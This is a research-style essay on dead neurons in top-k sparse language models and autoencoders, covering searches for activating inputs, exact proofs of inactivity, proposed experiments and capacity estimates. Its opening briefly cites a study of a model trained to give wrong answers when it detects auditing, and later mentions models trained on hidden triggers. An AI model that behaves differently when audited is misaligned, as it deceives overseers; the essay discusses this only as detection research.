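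Finding an input that makes a dead neuron fire should be easier than finding the password in one respect. The neuron's margin can be measured directly, whereas the password search aimed at the model's final answer. Graham and colleagues found that the choice of target makes a large difference. They studied another model, which gives wrong answers when the prompt suggests that someone is auditing it. Aiming at the answer failed completely, but aiming at an internal direction that distinguishes audit prompts from others produced the behaviour in nearly 100 per cent of cases. However, they had found that direction using examples of the trigger, and there are no such examples for a dead neuron. If the neuron's key was reset at random, the input that makes it fire may be an odd combination of tokens with no recognisable pattern.

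The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how often the same search succeeds when an activating input exists. Researchers could measure this on live neurons that fire very rarely, without using the passages known to activate them. Suppose the full procedure, including restarts, succeeds on 90 per cent of these neurons, and that before the search there was a 50 per cent chance that some text could activate a given dead neuron. If dead neurons that can be activated are as easy to activate as the rare ones, a failed search lowers that chance to about 9 per cent. With a success rate of 50 per cent, the chance falls only to 33 per cent. Dead neurons may well be harder to activate, so these figures are probably too low.

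Twenty failed searches may be hardly better evidence than one, because they may all fail for the same reason, such as the neuron needing three particular tokens together. Runs that start from different kinds of text, or that change several tokens at once, are more informative. Failed searches provide no evidence about texts they can't produce. For example, a search over 12-token prompts can't activate a neuron that responds only after 200 tokens.

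### Proofs that cover every input

For small networks, one can prove that a neuron never fires on a valid input. *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), by Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam, used such proofs to remove neurons without changing the network's output. *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (2021), by Serra, Kumar and colleagues, made the method much faster. In that paper, a neuron is "stably inactive" if its output is zero on every valid input. For an image network, the valid inputs might be all images with pixel values between 0 and 1, including pure noise.

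The proof treats the network as an optimisation problem. Each neuron gets a variable z, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 otherwise, and linear constraints tie z to the neuron's pre-activation and output. A solver looks for the valid input that maximises the pre-activation of the neuron being tested. If that maximum is zero or less, the neuron is stably inactive. Problems of this kind, which mix binary and continuous variables, are called mixed-integer linear programs. They can be very slow to solve, because the number of on-off patterns doubles with each additional neuron.

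Serra and colleagues exploit the fact that one input is enough to show that a neuron can fire, while proving that it can't requires covering all inputs. They first run the training data and rule out every neuron that fires. The solver then looks for inputs that activate as many of the remaining neurons as possible, and rules out those neurons too. When it proves that no input can activate any of the neurons left, they are all stably inactive. The same procedure also identifies neurons that are always active.

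In networks trained on handwritten digits with an L1 penalty on the weights, Serra and colleagues could remove about 20 per cent of neurons without changing the output on any valid image. Without the penalty, they could remove almost none. They also tried a shortcut, treating a neuron as fixed if it stayed on or stayed off for all the training data. Between 0.6 and 1.2 per cent of these neurons changed state on test images. That error is small, but the test images came from the same collections as the training images, so the result gives little evidence about unfamiliar inputs.

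The largest networks in these experiments had two layers of 800 neurons or five layers of 100, and Serra and colleagues say that the method doesn't apply to very large networks. The main Sparse Transformer has 40,960 feed-forward neurons, over 25 times as many as the larger of the two. Linear constraints also don't exactly describe some of its operations, since attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input and RMSNorm divides by the length of the running state. Texts are also sequences of separate tokens, not points in a continuous range like images, and the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length.

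A partial proof is still possible if it covers more inputs than text can actually produce. A neuron that stays silent on this larger set also stays silent on every text. In the first layer, for instance, the running state is the current token's vector plus the contribution of each attention head. If normalisation comes before attention, as is usual, each head's contribution is a weighted average of vectors that depend on one token each. Write e for a token's own vector and oₕ for what head h would contribute if it attended only to that token. With RMSNorm's learned multipliers absorbed into the key, the neuron can't fire on a text of any length if

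max(key · e) + Σ max(key · oₕ) ≤ 0

where each maximum runs over the whole vocabulary and the sum runs over the heads. RMSNorm's rescaling doesn't affect this, because dividing by a positive length can't change a sign. With eight heads, the check needs only nine maxima per neuron.

Few dead neurons would meet this condition. Among tens of thousands of tokens, at least one will nearly always score above zero, so a neuron's key would have to point away from almost the entire vocabulary. The condition also ignores competition for the top k places. Most dead neurons would therefore remain undecided, with no text known to activate them and no proof that none exists.

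## Does firing on unfamiliar inputs amount to hidden behaviour?

Making a dead neuron fire does not show that it learned anything about the input, because a random key can produce the same firing. Researchers therefore need more evidence to tell hidden behaviour from incidental firing.

### The case for rare patterns

Voita and colleagues left open the possibility that OPT's dead neurons respond to patterns too rare to appear in 20 million tokens. A word that occurs once in that much text would have appeared about 9,000 times in OPT's 180 billion training tokens, perhaps often enough for a neuron to learn it.

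The live neurons in the same half of the network make this plausible, because many of them are token detectors, which respond to a handful of tokens regardless of the text before them. A neuron counts as a token detector if it fires at least 95 per cent of the time when one of its tokens appears, and if those tokens account for at least 95 per cent of its firings. The tokens are usually variants of one word, such as "weather" and "Weather". Voita and colleagues found 5,351 token detectors in the 66-billion-parameter model. A detector for a word missing from the test data would never fire on that data, so it would look dead.

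There are too many dead neurons for words missing from the test text to explain them all. Each layer of this model has 36,864 neurons, so if more than 70 per cent of a layer is dead, over 25,800 neurons never fired. That is nearly five times the number of token detectors in the whole model. OPT's vocabulary has only about 50,000 tokens, and most of them probably occur somewhere in 20 million tokens of varied text. Most of the dead neurons would therefore have to respond to rare combinations of tokens. Such combinations are plentiful, and Voita and colleagues found that pairs and triples of tokens gave similar results to single tokens. But each dead neuron would need a pattern common enough in training to shape its weights and rare enough to be missing from the test text.

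Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers deal mostly with a limited number of simple patterns, so a large model can have a separate neuron for many of them. This would explain why larger models have more token detectors, but it is equally consistent with dead neurons being unused capacity, because once every useful pattern has a neuron, the remaining neurons have nothing to detect.

A neuron may also be silent because of a word's position in the text. Some OPT neurons, for example, fire only at the first few positions. In the smallest OPT model, ten neurons in the second layer fire over different ranges of positions and together cover every position. Voita and colleagues also trained a model without explicit information about position, and it still developed positional neurons, though without this regular pattern. The Sparse Transformer was trained on passages of 256 tokens, so position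 300 is unfamiliar to it even in a children's story. If a dead neuron fires only beyond position 256, it can't have learned to do so from examples at those positions.

Some neurons respond mainly to one language. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares activations across seven languages and describes neurons that are positive in one and negative in the other six. In a ReLU model, such a neuron would be dead on test data that doesn't include its language, even though it probably learned something about that language in training. Other neurons are negative in all seven languages and differ only in how far below zero they are. ReLU would set these neurons to zero in every language, so the difference would not affect the output.

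In *Sharing Matters*, Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024) tested BLOOMZ-7B, a multilingual model, on factual prompts translated into ten languages. They counted a neuron as inactive on a prompt if its value was zero or less on the last token in all ten languages. Fewer than 10 per cent of these neurons stayed inactive on every prompt, which Wang and colleagues take as a reason for caution about pruning. This is weak evidence about dead neurons, because each prompt tests a neuron on only ten tokens, whereas the dead neurons in OPT were silent for two million times as many. If the ten tokens were independent, a neuron that fires on a tenth of tokens would be inactive on about 35 per cent of prompts but would almost certainly fire on some others.

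Researchers could also count how many of the SAE latents that never fire on pretraining documents fire in chat conversations. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a suitable set-up, in which researchers trained a top-k SAE with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's activations from pretraining documents and then ran it on chat conversations.

A dead neuron that fires in chat may only repeat what live neurons already do. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) addresses a related problem in crosscoders, which resemble SAEs but describe two models at once, here a base model and its chat-tuned version. Some latents appear to belong only to the chat model because their output weights for the base model are close to zero. But the base model may represent the same thing through a different combination of latents, so the study counts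 a latent as chat-specific only if it passes further tests.

Researchers have trained models to respond to a rare trigger, which shows that inactivity on ordinary data can hide behaviour. However, the training data for those models included the trigger.

### The case for incidental firing

Random keys also fire on some inputs. In the four-neuron layer described earlier, C is silent on the test inputs but fires on (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). If we replace its key with one of the same length in a random direction, the new key can't win on the test inputs either. Its length limits its score to at most 5 on (2, 1) and (1, 2) and about 8.1 on (3, 2), while the winning scores are 8, 8 and 12.

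On (−1, −1), no other neuron has a positive pre-activation, so the replacement fires if its own is positive, which is true for half of all directions. On (−3, 1), it has to exceed B's score of 4, which it does for about 31 per cent of directions. C's firing on these inputs is therefore little evidence that it learned anything about them.

Unfamiliar text also contains tokens that never appeared in the training stories. These tokens have nearly random input vectors, which can activate neurons that no familiar word activates, but no neuron can have learned what the tokens mean.

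Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, treat an SAE latent as defective, a "fake feature", if it fires on more than 10 per cent of randomly generated token samples. This threshold identifies latents that fire too readily, so it is too high for detecting dead neurons that fire on unfamiliar inputs. A dead neuron that fires on one random token in 1,000 would pass as normal, although its firing rate would be at least 1,000 times its rate on the validation stories.

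Top-k training may also neglect rare patterns. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from 3,200 known features. The most common features appeared in about 6 per cent of samples and the rarest in about three per million. They trained SAEs with as many latents as features. The top-k SAE recovered 43 per cent of the features, compared with 7 to 9 per cent for the other three designs, but nearly all the features it found were among the most common.

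If the top-k SAE recovered exactly the most common 43 per cent, the rarest of these would be present in about one sample in 1,100. By contrast, a dead neuron in the Sparse Transformer fires less than once per million tokens. The comparison is rough, because a language model learns to predict tokens rather than reconstruct activations. But both kinds of training minimise an average error, to which a very rare pattern contributes little.

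### How to tell learned firing from accidental firing

As a control, researchers can draw random keys of the same length as each dead neuron's key and check how often each would reach the top k in that neuron's place. They should keep only random keys that are also silent on the original test data, because the dead neurons were themselves selected for being silent on it and the comparison would otherwise be unfair.

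Putting random keys into the trained model is a better control than using an untrained copy of the whole model, because the inputs stay the same and any difference comes from the keys. *Darkness Visible* (2026) compares a trained GPT-2 with a randomly initialised one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the highest overlap between the tokens that activated different "core" neurons was 0.998 in the trained model and 0.53 in the random copy. This is strong evidence that training shaped the network, but the neurons in the random copy also receive different inputs.

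A neuron that has learned a pattern should fire on passages with something in common. AutoInterp tests this with a language model, which describes the passages that activate a neuron most strongly and then uses the description to predict whether the neuron fires on other passages. The score is the share of correct predictions, so random guessing scores about 0.5. Korznikov and colleagues report an average score of 0.866 for 100 neurons from their main Sparse Transformer, and 0.605 for an ordinary transformer with the same validation loss.

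Random keys can also score well on this test. In one control in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues fixed an SAE's encoder weights at random values and trained only the rest, and about 30 per cent of its latents still scored above 0.7. A likely reason is that a random key responds to one region of activation space, where passages often have similar meanings. In the first layer, a random key might simply match the input vector for "Scalia". Its neuron may then fire whenever the name appears, and the description "the name Scalia" would predict its firings perfectly.

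Researchers should therefore also check whether the training data contained the pattern that makes the neuron fire. A dead neuron in the Sparse Transformer can't have learned to respond to computer code, because the model trained only on the children's stories in TinyStories. But it could have learned to respond to an animal's name that appears in a few of those stories and is more common in an encyclopedia. TinyStories is public, so researchers can count how often each triggering word or phrase occurs in it.

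Voita and colleagues found that over 80 per cent of OPT's token detectors, which are neurons that respond to single tokens, have values that point away from the tokens that trigger them. These values make the model less likely to predict those tokens next. A random value would point away from a given token half the time. Researchers could look for a similar excess among dead neurons that fire on single tokens, although the result would be weak evidence about any individual neuron.

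A neuron's firing counts as hidden behaviour only if it changes what the model predicts. To test this, researchers can switch the neuron off on the passages where it fires and see whether the predictions change. The effect would not show up in an average over ordinary text, because a dead neuron almost never fires there. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives separate scores for inputs inside and outside a neuron's class. For example, a neuron that responds to Hindi tokens scores 1.50 per cent inside its class and 0.00 per cent outside it.

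There are two ways to switch off a neuron in a top-k model. Setting its output to zero after selection leaves its place empty and measures what the neuron itself adds. Removing it before selection measures the effect of pruning it. When k = 8, for example, the ninth-ranked neuron then takes its place if that neuron's pre-activation is positive. The two results can differ, so an experiment should report both.

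The baseline must consist of neurons that were firing. Korznikov and colleagues found that switching off 11 random neurons hardly changed the probability of "eat" after a sentence about a hungry boy. But at most 40 of the model's 40,960 neurons fire on any one token, so a random set of 11 includes one that fires on the final token only about 1 per cent of the time. Over ten tokens of the prompt, the chance that any of the 11 fires is at most about one in ten. The experiment therefore shows that the model can do without silent neurons, but doesn't test whether it can do without a random neuron that fires.

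A better baseline is to keep the neuron's key and replace its value with random vectors of the same length. If the real value affects the output no differently from the random ones, we have no evidence that it encodes anything learned. A learned value should usually make the correct next token more likely. Wang and colleagues estimate this more quickly by multiplying the neuron's activation by the dot product of its value and the correct answer's embedding. The result is positive if the neuron favours the correct answer, but it ignores how later layers change the neuron's contribution.

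A useful effect does not prove that a neuron's key was learned. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested whether changing SAE latents could, for example, make a model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The SAE with random encoder weights scored 0.63, while fully trained SAEs scored 0.72 to 0.74. Training had fitted its output weights to the random keys, and each edit could change many latents at once. A dead neuron with random input and output weights should have a less useful effect.

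Conversely, a learned neuron may seem to have no effect because other neurons do the same job. Korznikov and colleagues found that, on the prompt "She brushed her hair and looked in the", the word "mirror" kept 96 per cent of its usual probability with only three neurons active, and about 90 per cent with only those three switched off. Finding no effect is therefore weaker evidence against hidden behaviour than finding a clear effect is for it.

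### A proposed experiment on the Sparse Transformer

No published study appears to have used these tests on the dead neurons of a top-k language model. The released Sparse Transformer with M = 64 and k = 8 would be a good place to start, since about 18,760 of its 81,920 neurons are dead. Researchers should first recount the neurons on all available validation stories and separate those that never fire from those that fire once or twice.

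They would then run the model on 10 million tokens from each of six sources, split into 256-token passages so that every position is familiar.

| Source | What is unfamiliar to the model |
|---|---|
| TinyStories training passages | Nothing |
| Children's stories by human authors | Some words, phrases and sentence structures |
| Encyclopedia articles | Most subjects and many tokens |
| Computer code | Nearly all the content and many tokens |
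| TinyStories passages with shuffled tokens | The order of the tokens |
| Tokens drawn evenly from the whole vocabulary | The order of the tokens and many of the tokens themselves |

The training passages might activate a neuron that stores memorised text. Comparing shuffled stories with random vocabulary helps separate the effects of word order and unfamiliar tokens. If a dead neuron fires on random vocabulary but not on shuffled stories, unfamiliar tokens are the likely cause.

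For every dead neuron, the researchers would draw ten random keys of the same length that do not fire on the validation stories, to serve as controls. They would record each firing of the dead neurons and controls, the passage where it happens, and how many times the triggering token or phrase occurs in the training stories. They would calculate AutoInterp scores for the neurons and controls that fire often enough. Finally, they would switch off each dead neuron on the passages where it fires and compare the effect with that of random values.

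The two explanations predict different results.

| Measurement | If the firing is incidental | If the neuron carries hidden behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Firing on TinyStories training passages | As rare as for the random keys | More frequent on a few particular words, phrases or repeated passages |
| What triggers the neuron | Often tokens or phrases that never occur in training | Patterns that occur in training, though rarely |
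| Firing on shuffled stories | Similar to the random keys | Continues if the neuron detects a word, mostly stops if it detects a phrase |
| AutoInterp score | Within the usual range for the random keys | Higher than for nearly all the random keys |
| Prediction error when the neuron is off | Unchanged or slightly lower on average | Higher, unless other neurons do the same job |
| Effect of the real value | Similar to the random values | Favours likely next tokens more than the random values do |

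If a neuron fires incidentally, switching it off should slightly reduce the average prediction error, because the neuron adds an arbitrary vector to the running state. But hidden behaviour could also make predictions worse, for example when a neuron stores a memorised phrase and that phrase appears in a new context. The researchers should therefore consider the measurements together, especially what triggers the neuron. If a neuron fires on a large share of tokens from one source, a different average input is a more likely explanation than a learned pattern.

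Neurons that remain silent on all six sources would stay unclassified. They may be unreachable, or they may need an input that only a targeted search would find.

### Avoiding false positives and missed neurons

With so many neurons, some will look meaningful by chance. Korznikov and colleagues based each neuron's AutoInterp score on 20 passages. A language model guessing at random gets at least 14 right, a score of 0.7 or higher, about 5.8 per cent of the time. At that rate, about 1,080 of the 18,760 neurons would reach 0.7 by chance. With 100 passages per neuron, as in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the expected number is less than one. That test uses 50 passages that activate the neuron, plus up to 15 more for writing the description, so a neuron would need to fire in about 65 different passages among the 10 million tokens.

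Longer tests reduce the effect of lucky guesses, but random keys can still have coherent contexts, so the researchers need to compare the dead neurons with the controls as a group. If every dead neuron fired often enough to get a score and behaved like a random key, about 188 of them would score as high as the top 1 per cent of the controls. If the neurons were also independent, the standard deviation would be about 14, so a count of 230 would be unlikely to arise by chance. The test could then detect hidden behaviour in as few as about 0.2 per cent of dead neurons. In practice, many neurons may respond to the same passages, so the margin should be wider.

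The researchers also need to know how often the tests would miss a neuron that has learned something. They could take several hundred live neurons with well-understood but rare triggers, such as a neuron that responds to "made sure", and remove every passage that activates them from the validation stories, so that they appear dead. As with a failed search for an input, finding nothing among the dead neurons would mean little unless the tests identified most of these live ones. Even a high success rate could overstate how well the tests work on the dead neurons, because patterns that appear somewhere in the validation stories are probably easier to find than patterns that don't.

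The periodic resets make incidental firing the more likely result in the Sparse Transformer. Finding many apparent hidden behaviours would be a reason to check the controls for mistakes before accepting the result. Repeating the experiment on a model with the same width and k but no resets would test the rare-pattern explanation more fairly.

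## Are dead neurons capacity the model could have used?

People often call a dead neuron unused capacity if it seems to have learned nothing. They may mean that deleting it wouldn't make the model's predictions worse, that the model would predict better if the neuron worked, or that the layer is wider than the task requires. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the others. Deleting a neuron may not harm predictions even if training could have made that neuron useful, and a model with thousands of dead neurons in a layer may still predict better than one with a narrower layer.

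### Deleting silent neurons

A neuron that never fires on a dataset adds nothing to the model's output on it, so deleting the neuron after training doesn't change that output. This also holds under a top-k rule, because a neuron that is never among the top k doesn't displace any other neuron.

Some neurons counted as dead still fire occasionally, but deleting them would hardly affect the model on ordinary text. In the Sparse Transformer with M = 64 and k = 8, each of the roughly 18,760 dead neurons fires less than once per million tokens. Together they fire on fewer than 2 per cent of tokens, and on most of those tokens deleting them would remove only one of up to 40 active neurons.

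A neuron that is silent partway through training might become useful later. Wild and Anderson tested this on their six-layer ReLU model. At step 50,000 of 1,000,000, they noted which neurons fired in the current batch and masked all the others to zero for the rest of training. This removed about 30 per cent of the neurons, yet they found no statistical difference in accuracy between runs with and without the mask. When they masked the same share of neurons at random, performance collapsed.

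The random mask confirms that the model depended on the neurons that were firing, but it removed far more activity than the main test did. In the finished model, about 9,800 of the 196,608 neurons fire on an average token, so a random 30 per cent includes about 2,900 of them. The main test masked about 59,500 silent neurons. Even if each later fired once in 10,000 tokens, masking them would remove only about six firings per token. A closer control would mask the least active neurons among those that did fire in the batch, to show how rarely a neuron must fire for the model to work without it.

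Average accuracy is also not very sensitive to what rarely firing neurons do. If the mask made one correct prediction in 10,000 wrong, accuracy would fall by only about 0.01 percentage points. Wild and Anderson don't report how small a difference they could have detected, so the mask could have reduced accuracy on rare inputs without their noticing.

The timing of the mask also matters, because a mask at the very start of training would have removed the last-layer neurons that only became active later. Masking probably becomes safe even later in the Sparse Transformer, where periodic resets give silent neurons repeated chances to become active.

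Deleting dead neurons saves computation. A top-k layer has to compute every pre-activation before it can find the k largest, so a dead neuron takes as much computation as a live one outside the top k. If only 8 of 16,384 neurons are active and the program skips the zeros when it adds up the values, nearly all the feed-forward work goes into computing pre-activations. Deleting 22.9 per cent of the neurons would then save almost that share of the work. For their gated layers, Cetin and colleagues wrote GPU programs that skip two of a neuron's three multiplications when its gate is zero, but the multiplication that computes the gate still runs for every neuron, including the dead ones, on every token.

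### Is the layer wider than it needs to be?

If 30 per cent of the neurons are silent and the model can do without them, a model 30 per cent narrower might seem sufficient. Wild and Anderson tested this with two training runs. The first used 32,768 neurons in every layer. The second started from scratch and gave each layer only as many neurons as it had ended up using in the first.

| Layer | Neurons used in first run | Share used (%) | Neurons used in second run | Share used (%) |
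|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,455 | 22.7 | 1,364 | 18.2 |
| 2 | 24,807 | 75.7 | 18,529 | 74.6 |
| 3 | 22,743 | 69.4 | 16,079 | 70.6 |
| 4 | 24,478 | 74.7 | 19,455 | 79.4 |
| 5 | 27,926 | 85.2 | 24,171 | 86.5 |
| 6 | 32,200 | 98.2 | 31,730 | 98.5 |

Each layer of the second model used about the same share of its neurons as in the first run, with the average silent share per layer going from 29.0 to 28.7 per cent, and the model performed substantially worse. If the silent neurons in the first run had been surplus, the second model should have used nearly all of its neurons. The silent share of the whole model did fall, from 29 to 20 per cent, but only because the first layer, where most neurons go silent, now held about 5 per cent of the model's neurons instead of a sixth.

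Together with the masking test, this result shows that a model can manage with about 70 per cent of its neurons after training has selected them, but not if it starts with that number. Wild and Anderson suggest that only some randomly initialised neurons suit the features a layer tends to learn. A wider layer would then help by providing more candidates, even though many of them end up silent.

Alternatively, the neurons may have helped the model learn before they stopped firing, which for most of them probably happened thousands of steps into training. To separate the two explanations, researchers could retrain the wide model from the same initial weights, but with every neuron that later went silent deleted before the first step. If this model did as well as the original, the starting weights of the surviving neurons would explain the result. If it did worse, the deleted neurons must have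 contributed early in training.

The second run was a fairly mild test for most layers. The first layer lost more than three-quarters of its width, but the others lost between 2 and 31 per cent. Wild and Anderson also compared models with 8,192, 16,384 and 32,768 neurons per layer and found that narrower models used a larger share of their neurons in a batch. They note that this would fit a model that needs some minimum number of neurons and gains less from each additional one. The share of silent neurons may therefore be some guide to surplus width, but subtracting the silent neurons doesn't give the width a new model should have.

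The Sparse Transformer, which uses a top-k rule, provides similar evidence. Korznikov and colleagues report that validation loss fell with every increase in width, so at k = 8 the model with the widest layers had a lower loss than one half as wide, even though thousands of its neurons were dead.

The width the task requires also depends on k. Korznikov and colleagues found that a model with M = 4 and no cap reaches the same validation loss as their main model with M = 32 and k = 8. The uncapped model has 1,024 neurons per layer, while the main model has 8,192. They also trained an uncapped layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the main model's third layer. It reached a normalised squared error of 0.078, where zero would be a perfect copy. For each neuron in the uncapped layer, about 150 of the main model's neurons accounted for 80 per cent of its activity. A layer of 8,192 neurons is therefore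 much wider than the stories require if every neuron may fire, but the extra width makes up for the limit of eight active neurons.

### What revived units add

To find out whether a model would predict better if its dead neurons worked, researchers have to compare it with one that has fewer dead neurons. The most detailed such comparisons come from sparse autoencoders.

Simon and colleagues trained SAEs with k = 16 on a middle layer of the protein model ESM3, with and without mean-centring. Mean-centring subtracts the average input, which otherwise leaves many latents dead. They then counted how many of 187 biological concepts from the protein database Swiss-Prot each SAE captured, meaning that at least one latent had an F1 score above 0.7 for the concept. A latent scores this high only if it fires on most instances of the concept and on little else.

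| Latents in the SAE | Concepts captured without centring | Concepts captured with centring |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

A centred SAE with 2,048 latents captured 100 concepts, while an ordinary one with 8,192 captured 73. Centring the smallest SAE added 39 concepts, while quadrupling its size without centring added only 12.

More live latents can't be the whole explanation. By the end of a training run on this layer, about 75 per cent of an ordinary SAE's latents were dead. If the same share died in the ordinary SAE with 8,192 latents, about 2,048 were still alive, as many as the small centred SAE had in total. The centred SAE still captured 27 more concepts, so centring must also have improved the latents that would have survived without it, possibly because they no longer had to reproduce the average input.

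Other tests by Simon and colleagues also favoured centring. They built artificial data from known directions and measured how closely the nearest latent matched each one. The average cosine similarity was 0.97 with centring and 0.38 without it. On ESM3, centring also roughly doubled the number of latents that scored above 0.5 on a measure of how similar in meaning the inputs that most strongly activate a latent are.

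But a lower share of dead latents doesn't guarantee a better SAE. Simon and colleagues also tried rescaling each ESM3 activation vector to a standard length with LayerNorm. This reduced the share of dead latents to about 20 per cent, but the SAE captured fewer concepts than the ordinary one.

Reviving latents also failed to help in a medical search system. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, trained top-k SAEs on embeddings, vectors that represent whole texts. Their system ranks documents by how similar their active latents are to those of the question. In an SAE with 9,216 latents and k = 64, trained on embeddings from Google's Gemini model, 29.4 per cent of latents never fired on the training texts. Adding AuxK, which trains dead latents on the error that live ones leave, reduced this to 0.4 per cent. With k = 128, it reduced the share from 14.1 to 2.0 per cent.

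Retrieval did not improve in either case. Bouchacourt and Brison scored it with a measure that runs to 100 and is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. On test questions from the collection used for training, scores with and without AuxK were on par. On five other medical collections, each tested at both values of k, AuxK was on par in seven of the ten comparisons and worse in three. The largest drop was from 39.57 to 33.12, on questions about medical sciences with k = 64.

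A likely reason is that the system already had enough latents. With k at 256 or below, Bouchacourt and Brison found that the smallest SAE they tried matched or beat the larger ones on every dataset. On ESM3, by contrast, larger centred SAEs kept capturing more concepts. Reviving dead units should help most when the live ones can't represent everything useful for the task.

The evidence from language models is less direct. Cetin and colleagues report that mild L1 penalties set over 99 per cent of activations to zero with a negligible effect on downstream performance. Many neurons were inactive at the penalty they recommend, so a model can perform well without using all of them. But the penalty also changes how the other neurons behave, which makes it hard to tell what the inactive ones would have added.

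Comparing learning rates has the same problem. In Wild and Anderson's model, lowering the peak learning rate from 0.003 to 0.001 reduced the share of silent neurons from 30.3 to 22.8 per cent, but they kept the higher rate as their standard because it gave the best performance. The model with more live neurons therefore did not predict better, although it might have done even worse with more silent neurons.

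### Estimating the cost in the Sparse Transformer

Nobody appears to have revived the dead neurons in a top-k language model and measured the change in loss. The formula Korznikov and colleagues fitted to their models, loss ∝ M^(−0.038) × k^(−0.015), allows a rough estimate.

Suppose a dead neuron contributes nothing, so that a model in which a share s of the neurons is dead predicts only as well as a fully live model of width (1 − s)M. The dead neurons then multiply the loss by

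(1 − s)^(−0.038)

With 22.9 per cent of neurons dead at M = 64 and k = 8, this factor is 0.771^(−0.038), or about 1.01, so the dead neurons would raise the loss by about 1 per cent, or 0.014 on a predicted loss of 1.404. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the width exponent, −0.041 to −0.034, gives a range of 0.9 to 1.1 per cent.

| Model | Dead share | Live neurons per layer | Width with as many live neurons | Estimated rise in loss |
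|---|---|---|---|---|
| M = 64, k = 8 | 22.9% | 12,632 | M = 49.3 | 0.99% |
| M = 64, k = 16 | 15.7% | 13,812 | M = 54.0 | 0.65% |
| M = 32, k = 8 | 3.5% | 7,905 | M = 30.9 | 0.14% |

A 1 per cent rise in loss matters in these models because loss changes slowly with both width and k. According to the formula, doubling the width lowers the loss by only 2.6 per cent. A designer would have to raise k from 8 to about 15 to get a 1 per cent improvement. Reviving the dead neurons could therefore be worthwhile for anyone who wants to keep k small so that the neurons are easier to interpret.

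The formula isn't accurate enough to show whether the model actually incurs this penalty. At M = 32 and k = 8, it predicts a loss of 1.441, but Korznikov and colleagues measured 1.466, a difference of 1.7 per cent. The formula explains 94.4 per cent of the variation in loss across the models, with a typical error of about 1.3 per cent. The variation between runs is also unknown because only one random seed was used.

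Dead neurons might have a detectable effect on how width and k interact. Under the formula, doubling the width lowers the loss by the same percentage at every k. Dead neurons accumulate only when the layer is wide and k is small, so they should make extra width less useful in that range. Korznikov and colleagues found that the losses differ slightly from a simple product of a width factor and a k factor. By their figures, the difference is about 1 per cent of the loss, which is large enough to include an effect of dead neurons. But anything else that makes very wide layers less effective at small k would produce the same pattern.

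The estimate could be too low because the fit includes the models with the most dead neurons. If these neurons raise the loss, the fitted exponent understates the value of live width. The estimate could also be too high, because Wild and Anderson's second run suggests that starting with more neurons helps even if many of them later go silent. In that case, the M = 64 model would predict better than a fully live model with M = 49.3, and its dead neurons would raise the loss by less than 1 per cent.

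An experiment could measure how dead neurons affect the loss by training three versions of the model with k = 8. One would repeat the existing design with 16,384 neurons per layer. Another would have the same width and use a method such as AuxK to keep nearly all the neurons alive. The last would start with only 12,632 neurons per layer, the number live in the existing model. If keeping the neurons alive lowered the loss, the dead neurons would have been capacity the model could use. If the narrower version did worse than the existing design, the neurons that died must have helped earlier in training, either by doing useful work or by giving training more candidates to choose from. Some neurons in the narrower version would probably die as well, so the researchers would also have to compare the numbers of live neurons.

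The researchers would need to train each version with several random seeds. If the loss varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 per cent, for example, they would need about five runs of each version for a good chance of detecting a difference of 1 per cent. They should also apply the same revival method to a model with M = 8, where hardly any neurons die. If the loss falls there too, the method must be improving the model in some way other than reviving dead neurons.

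## What can a reader of the model conclude from its dead neurons?

Someone who studies a model may claim to have explained its neurons, delete the dead ones, treat them as evidence of unused capacity, or keep testing until every neuron has fired. A count of dead neurons isn't enough to justify any of these, though a weaker version of each is usually justified.

### Averages that leave out dead neurons

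AutoInterp, which scores a language model's description of a neuron, needs passages that make the neuron fire. Korznikov and colleagues tested each description on ten passages that activated the neuron and ten that did not. If the passages came from the validation stories, a dead neuron fired at most twice, too few times to supply ten activating passages. The method also excludes some live neurons, because ten firings in about 2.5 million tokens is four times the rate below which a neuron counts as dead.

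The average score of 0.866 for the main Sparse Transformer comes from 100 neurons that Korznikov and colleagues describe as randomly sampled. Since 3.5 per cent of the model's neurons are dead, a random sample of 100 has only about a 3 per cent chance of containing no dead neurons. They probably skipped or replaced the dead ones, although they don't mention it. Scoring every dead neuron at 0.5, the level of random guessing, would lower the average only to 0.853. In the widest model with k = 8, 22.9 per cent of neurons are dead, so if the live neurons also averaged 0.866, including the dead ones would lower the average to 0.782.

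The share of dead units can be much larger in sparse autoencoders. Gao and colleagues, in their work on scaling these networks, cite one with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive. An average over the live latents would cover about 35 per cent of the total.

Delphi, a pipeline from the research organisation EleutherAI that is widely used for SAEs and transcoders, also generates its explanations from text that activates the latent. An EleutherAI researcher has said that, as far as they knew, Delphi silently excluded all dead latents, and mentioned a proposed change that would log this more clearly. The documentation for version 0.1.3, *Automated Interpretability*, recommends recording activations on at least 10 million tokens and lists the summary figures that Delphi logs, such as F1 scores. It doesn't mention dead latents, so it leaves unclear whether the change was made.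 Users can check whether any latents were excluded by comparing the number they requested with the number that received a score.

Even for live neurons, the average accuracy doesn't show how often a description is right when it predicts firing. The neuron fires in half the test passages, but a neuron in a very sparse model may fire in only one passage in 1,000. If a description is right 86.6 per cent of the time, both when the neuron fires and when it doesn't, it would wrongly predict firing in about 134 of those 1,000 passages, though the neuron fires in only one.

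*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, the paper behind Delphi, proposes intervention scoring, which doesn't need activating text. It judges whether changing a latent's activation has an interpretable effect, and it explains some latents that other methods miss. Researchers could force a dead neuron on and score it this way, but they would have to choose the strength arbitrarily, and the effect would show only what the neuron's output does, not which input, if any, makes it fire. A high average score therefore supports a claim only about neurons that fire often enough on the stated data to be scored, and researchers should report how many neurons they couldn't score.

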